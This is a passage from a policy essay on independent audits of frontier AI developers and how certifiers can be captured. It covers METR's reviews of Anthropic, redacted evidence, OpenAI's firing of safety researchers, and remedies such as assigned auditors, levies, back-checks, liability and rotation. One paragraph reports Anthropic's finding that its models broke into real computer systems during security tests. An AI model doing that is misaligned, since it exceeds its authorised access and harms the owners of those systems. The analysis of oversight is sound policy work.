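METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It found several supporting claims weak, and its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

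In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but criticized the case for it. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written that criticism. Anthropic may have been right each time. But it is easier for an evaluator to call an argument weak than to say that a company is endangering the public, and METR has not yet had to publish a finding of danger about Anthropic's models. The veto adds further doubt, because the public might never have heard of a review that Anthropic blocked.

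### When the evidence is secret

The November assessment tested how useful METR's new access was to outsiders. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

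Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It could redact any non-public information from this assessment, presumably because the work began in August, before Anthropic announced much narrower categories for redaction in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

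Anthropic's reason is plausible, and a safety evaluator has its own reason not to speed up other developers. But a reader who doubts METR's estimate can't check it, and a second evaluator could check it only if Anthropic gave it access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

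The access did reveal how close to twofold the speed-up from AI might be, which Anthropic's public report had obscured. That report, published in August, described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate on that measure, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

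Preparing for an outside evaluator can also expose problems before the evaluator finds them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and reported three. While assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

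### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

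The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is right, other employees may become more cautious, because they can't easily tell which disclosures to METR would get them fired. An evaluator might then hear less even if no one restricts its formal access. OpenAI's approved lists, announced five weeks later, make it clearer which conversations are safe, but also give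 management more control over them.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, describes four levels of assurance that differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much it has to trust the company.

| Level | What the audit involves | Access and trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems | Limited non-public information; heavy reliance on what the company provides |
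| 2 | A broader audit that includes risks at the level of the whole company | More non-public information; less reliance on the company's statements |
| 3 | Deeper and more lasting scrutiny | Much more extensive access, so that the auditor can verify most of what it is told |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company |

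The paper recommends level 1 as a general baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to level 2, since it covers the company's practices and draws on internal data and interviews. Transluce's pilot is nearer to level 1, although it includes the models' unedited reasoning and some internal tests. METR's October review doesn't fit neatly at either level, because it covered company-wide risks but relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written.

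A higher level requires more access, and unless a law guarantees that access, the evaluator becomes more dependent on the company's cooperation. The paper's warning about auditors competing for contracts from the companies they audit therefore applies to access as well as money. A developer could reward a friendly evaluator with more access to its systems, and that evaluator's report would then look more authoritative than a critic's.

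### Whether reputation is enough

Publication rights and reputation are arguably enough for now. METR's standing depends on outsiders believing it, and it has published criticism of a company that could have vetoed some of that criticism. Because there are so few credible evaluators, a developer that expelled one would attract attention and struggle to replace it. METR also doesn't depend on a single developer for access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, although each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

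These protections depend on the current market, which compulsory audits will change. Once the law requires annual reports, developers will need auditors that can deliver them on time, and firms will enter the market to earn fees. Accenture's involvement at Anthropic is an early sign of this. A large consultancy has the staff to audit several developers at once, but it also sells many other services to companies that use AI, and its reputation depends much less on frontier safety than METR's does. RINA survived its failure in Karachi because its reputation also rested mostly on other work.

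More auditors would also make it easier to replace a strict one without attracting attention. If Anthropic dropped METR today, journalists would ask why. If it switched between two of ten commercial auditors in 2030, few people outside the industry might notice. Vehicle testing stations in New York passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby, and AI auditors would face a similar temptation to be lenient, with far larger clients.

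Evaluators will therefore probably become more dependent on developers, although METR's reviews show that this is not inevitable. Evaluators can slow the process by insisting on the rights METR and Transluce negotiated, which let them publish without a company veto and disclose what the company withheld. They can best do this now, while developers have few credible alternatives. Later entrants that compete for fees will find it harder to refuse weaker terms.

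## Ways to make certifiers harder to capture

Lawmakers and scheme owners can change who chooses the certifier, who pays it, who repeats its work and what it loses when it is wrong. That way, they don't have to rely on evaluators to negotiate good terms for themselves. Other industries have tried many of these changes, but usually several at once, so the evidence for any single one is limited.

### Assigning the certifier

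American policymakers long hoped that more competition would improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, a third agency in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had dominated. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport industry.

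Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained bond yields less well. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. Companies with S&P's riskier "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with "investment" grades when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where default was hard to predict. This seems unlikely, because companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew. One explanation they offer is that the older agencies expected less future business and so had less reason to protect their reputations, which matches the honesty condition.

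The finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined it and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved industry effects. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P's ratings of government bonds were higher after Fitch gained share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. Competition may not always corrupt ratings, but it is not a reliable way to prevent capture.

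Senator Al Franken proposed a more direct remedy in 2010. Issuers of structured finance products, such as bonds backed by pools of mortgages, chose the agency that rated them. Under Franken's amendment, a board would have assigned an agency to each new product at random, according to HousingWire. Issuers could then not have rewarded a lenient agency with their next deal.

The Senate passed the amendment, but the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, replaced it with a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. After the study, the U.S. Code (2010) required the SEC to set up an assignment system, using Franken's unless it found a better one, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate." The SEC published its report in December 2012, five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the report compared assignment with two alternatives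 and recommended a roundtable. The SEC held the roundtable on 14 May 2013 (*Credit Ratings Roundtable*, 2013) but did not set up an assignment system afterwards.

Assignment has practical difficulties. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) estimated that three of the eight agencies registered to rate structured products had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings. A lottery with equal odds would have given each of the five smaller agencies an eighth of new deals, far more than it could handle, while weighting the lottery by size would have protected the three largest agencies' dominance. Congress also asked the SEC to consider whether investors would treat assignment as government backing.

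A more basic objection is that guaranteed work gives a certifier little reason to do it well. The regulator can provide a reason by tying pay or future assignments to accuracy, as the Gujarat experiment did in its second year. Defaults eventually show which agencies rated bonds accurately, but for most AI systems someone would have to repeat the audits to learn whether a certifier was accurate.

The regulator could also collect fees from all developers and pay auditors from a common pool. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that even a small levy could support many more auditors, though it doesn't recommend a particular payment model because the evidence is limited. A levy of 0.2% of revenue would raise at least $1 million a year from each developer above the Illinois threshold. The pool should pay more than an audit costs, so that auditors have something to lose by cheating. Developers could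 still lobby together for a smaller levy or a friendlier administrator.

### Payment by insurers

An insurer that covers an AI company's losses wants an accurate estimate of the company's risks, so *Frontier AI Auditing* considers insurers natural buyers of audits. Insurers can also reward safer conduct with lower premiums. Moreira Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial building owners who, after insurers raised prices, made improvements such as new roofs to negotiate better rates.

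The AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and links audits against it to insurance cover. How much this helps depends on who pays the claims. A company that sells cover but passes the losses to another insurer has much the same reason to approve a client as any paid certifier.

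*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that AI liability cover with limits in the tens of millions of dollars appeared in 2025 and 2026, while general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. These limits weaken an insurer's interest in preventing catastrophes. With a limit of $50 million, an insurer loses no more from a billion-dollar disaster than from a $50 million accident. It also loses nothing from harm that never leads to a claim, such as most unfair rejections by hiring software.

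Bauer also shows why an insurer might never audit the firms it insures. The model concerns professional firms, such as radiology practices, that use AI and promise to compensate clients for errors their staff miss. An insurer bears part of the cost and can inspect whether the staff are still skilled enough to catch errors. In the equilibrium Bauer studies, only careful firms make the promise, so the insurer may have little reason to inspect them.

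A simplified example shows why an insurer might not audit the firms it covers. Suppose a careful firm causes $20,000 in claims a year and a careless one $80,000. The insurer charges every firm $62,500, which is the profession's average claims of $50,000 plus 25%, so it keeps $42,500 from each careful firm. If an audit proved that a firm was careful, the premium would fall to $25,000 and the insurer would keep only $5,000, minus the cost of the audit. If the insurer already based its premium on careful firms' low claims, the audit would earn it nothing. In both cases the insurer does best not to audit, even though an audit would benefit the firm and its clients.

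This result may not fully apply to AI developers. It assumes each firm's skill is fixed, so it leaves out claims that an insurer could prevent by finding problems early. But an insurer's audit would also benefit people who pay the insurer nothing, so insurers would probably buy too few audits. Bauer suggests that insurers disclose how closely they inspect clients and sell inspection separately from cover, but then the inspected company would again be the one paying for the inspection.

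### Payment by buyers

Buyers have the clearest interest in a truthful audit. In supplier factories, auditors recorded more violations when the brand buying the goods paid them than when the factory did. But if one hospital pays to test diagnostic software and the result becomes public, every other hospital can use it for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. If somebody organized them, fifty hospitals could split the cost of a $200,000 test and pay $4,000 each.

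Stahl and Strausz found a less obvious drawback. Suppose 40% of products are good. A good product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 55 to make, while a bad one is worth 20 and costs nothing to make. If sellers pay for certification, only makers of good products buy it, so buyers can tell that an uncertified product is bad.

If buyers pay for certification, a missing certificate means only that nobody ordered a test. Makers of good products charge a high price, some makers of bad ones copy it, and buyers sometimes pay for a test before buying. The certifier earns most when buyers are as uncertain as possible. If tests cost it nothing to run, its most profitable fee in this example is 20. Good products and two thirds of bad ones are then priced at 60, and a product at that price is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers who see that price order a test two thirds of the time. In about 13%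 of all cases, a buyer pays 60 for a product worth 20.

The comparison rests on five assumptions:

- The certifier always reports truthfully.
- The seller knows the product's quality.
- Quality is objective.
- Certification is voluntary.
- The certifier charges at least what a test costs.

Stahl and Strausz assume a truthful certifier, so their model leaves out capture, the main reason to change who pays. They acknowledge that severe enough capture could justify making investors pay for credit ratings. Their assumption about the seller's knowledge is also doubtful for AI developers, and buying a compulsory audit reveals nothing about a company's quality. The model is therefore a better argument for letting vendors pay for an objective test of diagnostic software than for letting frontier developers pay their safety auditors.

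When sellers pay for certification, buyers can be left without information about quality even if the certifier is honest. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024), the most profitable form of certification leaves some sellers uninformed about their own product, so buyers can't treat a missing certificate as proof of bad quality.

However, if a government or charity subsidizes tests enough, having buyers pay can work better than having sellers pay, because buyers can keep sellers honest by testing only some products. Stahl and Strausz also mention Stiftung Warentest, a state-supported consumer-testing organization. It used to order products from their makers, but after finding that a producer had manipulated the test items, it now buys them in shops. An AI tester could similarly use an ordinary customer's account, although this would not reveal how a developer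 uses models internally.

### Back-checks and liability

A certifier has more reason to be honest if someone is likely to discover a false pass, no matter who pays the certifier. In the earlier honesty example, the certifier's future business is worth 900 today. With a 5% chance of detection, it would resist a dishonest gain of up to 45 (0.05 × 900). Raising that chance to 20% raises the limit to 180 (0.2 × 900).

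| Chance of detection | Other conditions | Limit on the dishonest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 45 |
| 20% | None | 180 |
| 20% | A competitor takes half the business | 90 |
| 20% | Exposure takes ten periods longer | About 63 |
| 5% | Detection also brings a penalty worth 900 today | 90 |
| 20% | Detection also brings a penalty worth 900 today | 360 |

Back-checks could raise the chance of detecting a false pass from 5% to 20%. Suppose a scheme repeats a fifth of its audits, roughly the rate at which Gujarat's back-checks repeated readings. If the original 5% chance remains, the back-checks must catch about 79% of the false passes they re-examine to bring the total to 20%. That seems feasible when checking an error rate on medical scans, but much less so when judging whether a company's risk assessment is adequate.

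If a repeat audit costs as much as the original, the total bill rises by a fifth. Developers can also reasonably object that each additional auditor with access to their secrets increases the risk of a leak.

Even a 20% chance of detection would not make a certifier independent of a very large client. In the simplified model of capture, one client could then safely supply at most a fifth of the certifier's profit, but in the Illinois example, an auditor with four clients gets a quarter of its profit from each. In a market that small, back-checks work best if the auditor is also assigned.

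Liability increases what a certifier loses when someone discovers a false pass. Raising the limit from 45 to 180 through liability alone, with detection still at 5%, would require damages worth 2,700 today. That is three times the value of the certifier's future business, and the certifier would need insurance or large reserves to pay it. If payment came 17 years later, about as long as the PIP litigation took to settle TÜV's liability in France, the damages would have to be about 16,000.

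Insurance for certifiers would help victims collect damages, but it would also protect a careless certifier unless premiums reflected the certifier's record. Strict liability for every accident might lead certifiers to refuse to certify useful products that carry some risk. A narrower rule would make them liable only for negligent checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices.

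### Refusals, rotation and advice

Publishing refusals and failed audits makes it harder to shop for a certificate. In the earlier shopping example, a public record that stopped a substandard client after two refusals would cut the client's chance of getting a certificate from 65% to 19%. The record would have to include withdrawn applications, which the EU AI Act's rule on sharing refusals leaves out. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

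Publishing refusals makes a false pass more valuable to the client. If a public refusal would cost a company an additional 200 in lost sales, the company could offer its certifier up to 200 more to avoid one. That alone exceeds the limit of 180 in the improved honesty example. Sharing refusals only with regulators and other certifiers would reduce this temptation, but buyers would learn less. If refusals are public, companies that fear publicity might also stay out of a voluntary scheme.

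Rotation limits how long an auditor can profit from pleasing one client. In the rehiring example from Illinois, a favorable report was worth about $1.9 million in later profit. If the law limited auditors to three years with the same client, a favorable report would be worth about $650,000 in the first year, $360,000 in the second and nothing in the third.

The evidence for rotating auditors is weak, since a three-year limit did not stop misreporting in Gujarat. Rotation also loses knowledge, because a new auditor has to learn how a developer's systems work and may depend on the developer's explanations in the meantime. A fixed three-year contract that the developer couldn't end early would remove the yearly threat of dismissal and give the auditor time to learn the systems.

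Auditors may also hope for a job with the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. California requires one only for people who move from a client to its auditor.

Bans on selling advice to audit clients remove another source of income that a strict auditor could lose. An auditor that earns $1 million a year from auditing a client and $3 million from advising it has four times as much to lose as one that earns only the audit fee. Such bans already apply to certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001, but nobody has measured how much they improve AI audits. The bans should also cover referral deals like those in the SOC 2 market. Because advice can pay better than auditing, a ban may drive skilled people out of auditing unless audit fees rise.

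### Regulatory markets and public testing

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a larger change, in which governments would set the results they want, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieve those results. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write rules, monitor its clients and penalize them. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continually checks samples of their transactions. Clark works for Anthropic, which these regulators could oversee.

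Hadfield and Clark argue that governments struggle to turn broad aims into technical rules, while standards written by industry leave important value judgments to people who aren't accountable to voters. They expect competition to encourage private regulators to invest in better tools. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their proposal and adds that AI agents could let a small team of regulators do much more.

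Companies would still pay their regulator and could choose a lenient one, so the system depends on the government being able to recognize leniency from results. It could do so for payment fraud, because a bank processes enough transactions to distinguish a 1% fraud rate from a 2% rate, but not for rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator keeps each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe at 1% a year, a lenient one allows 5%, and each oversees four developers for five years. The good regulator has an 82% chance of a clean record, but the lenient one still has a 36% chance, and a bad record would identify it only after a catastrophe.

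Hadfield and Clark want governments to audit the private regulators in their proposed regulatory markets. The study of government bonds offers some support, since it found that regulatory pressure weakened rating agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

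Governments can also test AI systems themselves, so that the developer neither chooses nor pays the tester. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and estimates that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The institute's size suggests that a government can hire the staff for this work, though Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector will build the necessary technology.

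Public testers also have conflicts of interest. A government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, and it can cut the budget of an institute that embarrasses them. Without a legal right of access, a public tester also depends on developers' cooperation, as METR does. A single institute could not examine every hiring tool or medical device. It would probably do more good by testing the most dangerous systems and rechecking a random sample of private audits.

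### Certificates in tiers

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent certificates with several tiers. It compares ten existing instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, and finds that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. The basic tier would rely on evidence many developers already produce, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would require progressively stronger evidence of good results in actual use. A hospital could then compare how well vendors had demonstrated benefits to patients.

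The paper, published in July, responds to the objection that this is a job for the law by arguing that the law sets a minimum but often arrives late, and that certification can give buyers a signal in the meantime. It acknowledges that certificates may change little if buyers ignore them, so it recommends that procurement rules, insurance prices and investors' checks take them into account.

The paper's example of a voluntary report that became practically compulsory is SOC 2, which large buyers began to demand from their suppliers. Some of those buyers apparently never read the reports, which makes the precedent less encouraging. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognize that industry can capture certifiers, and call for public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts and regular checks that certifiers reach consistent results. But they don't settle who should choose or pay the certifier.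 Until that is settled, a company might pay a lenient certifier to award it each higher tier.

### Where the remedies conflict

Strict entry rules keep out incompetent certifiers but reduce capacity. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. If there were 300 and a third had recently worked for a developer, a strict waiting period could leave 200 eligible. Rotation requires several qualified auditors for each client, and back-checks require one more.

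As the medical-device queues suggest, a shortage of certifiers can make them more independent, but it also delays safe products and pressures lawmakers to postpone the rules.

Heavy liability favors large auditors over small ones. A large consultancy can insure itself against a damages award that would bankrupt a small nonprofit, but its reputation depends less on AI safety than the nonprofit's does. Lawmakers could cap damages for small auditors, but victims might then receive less compensation.

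Back-checks, or repeat audits, are a sensible place to start because their results can guide the other rules. If a scheme records who paid each auditor, how long the auditor had worked for the client and whether it also sold advice, back-checks can show which of these factors are associated with false passes. The scheme can then introduce only the restrictions that address the problems it finds, and avoid using up scarce auditors on the rest.
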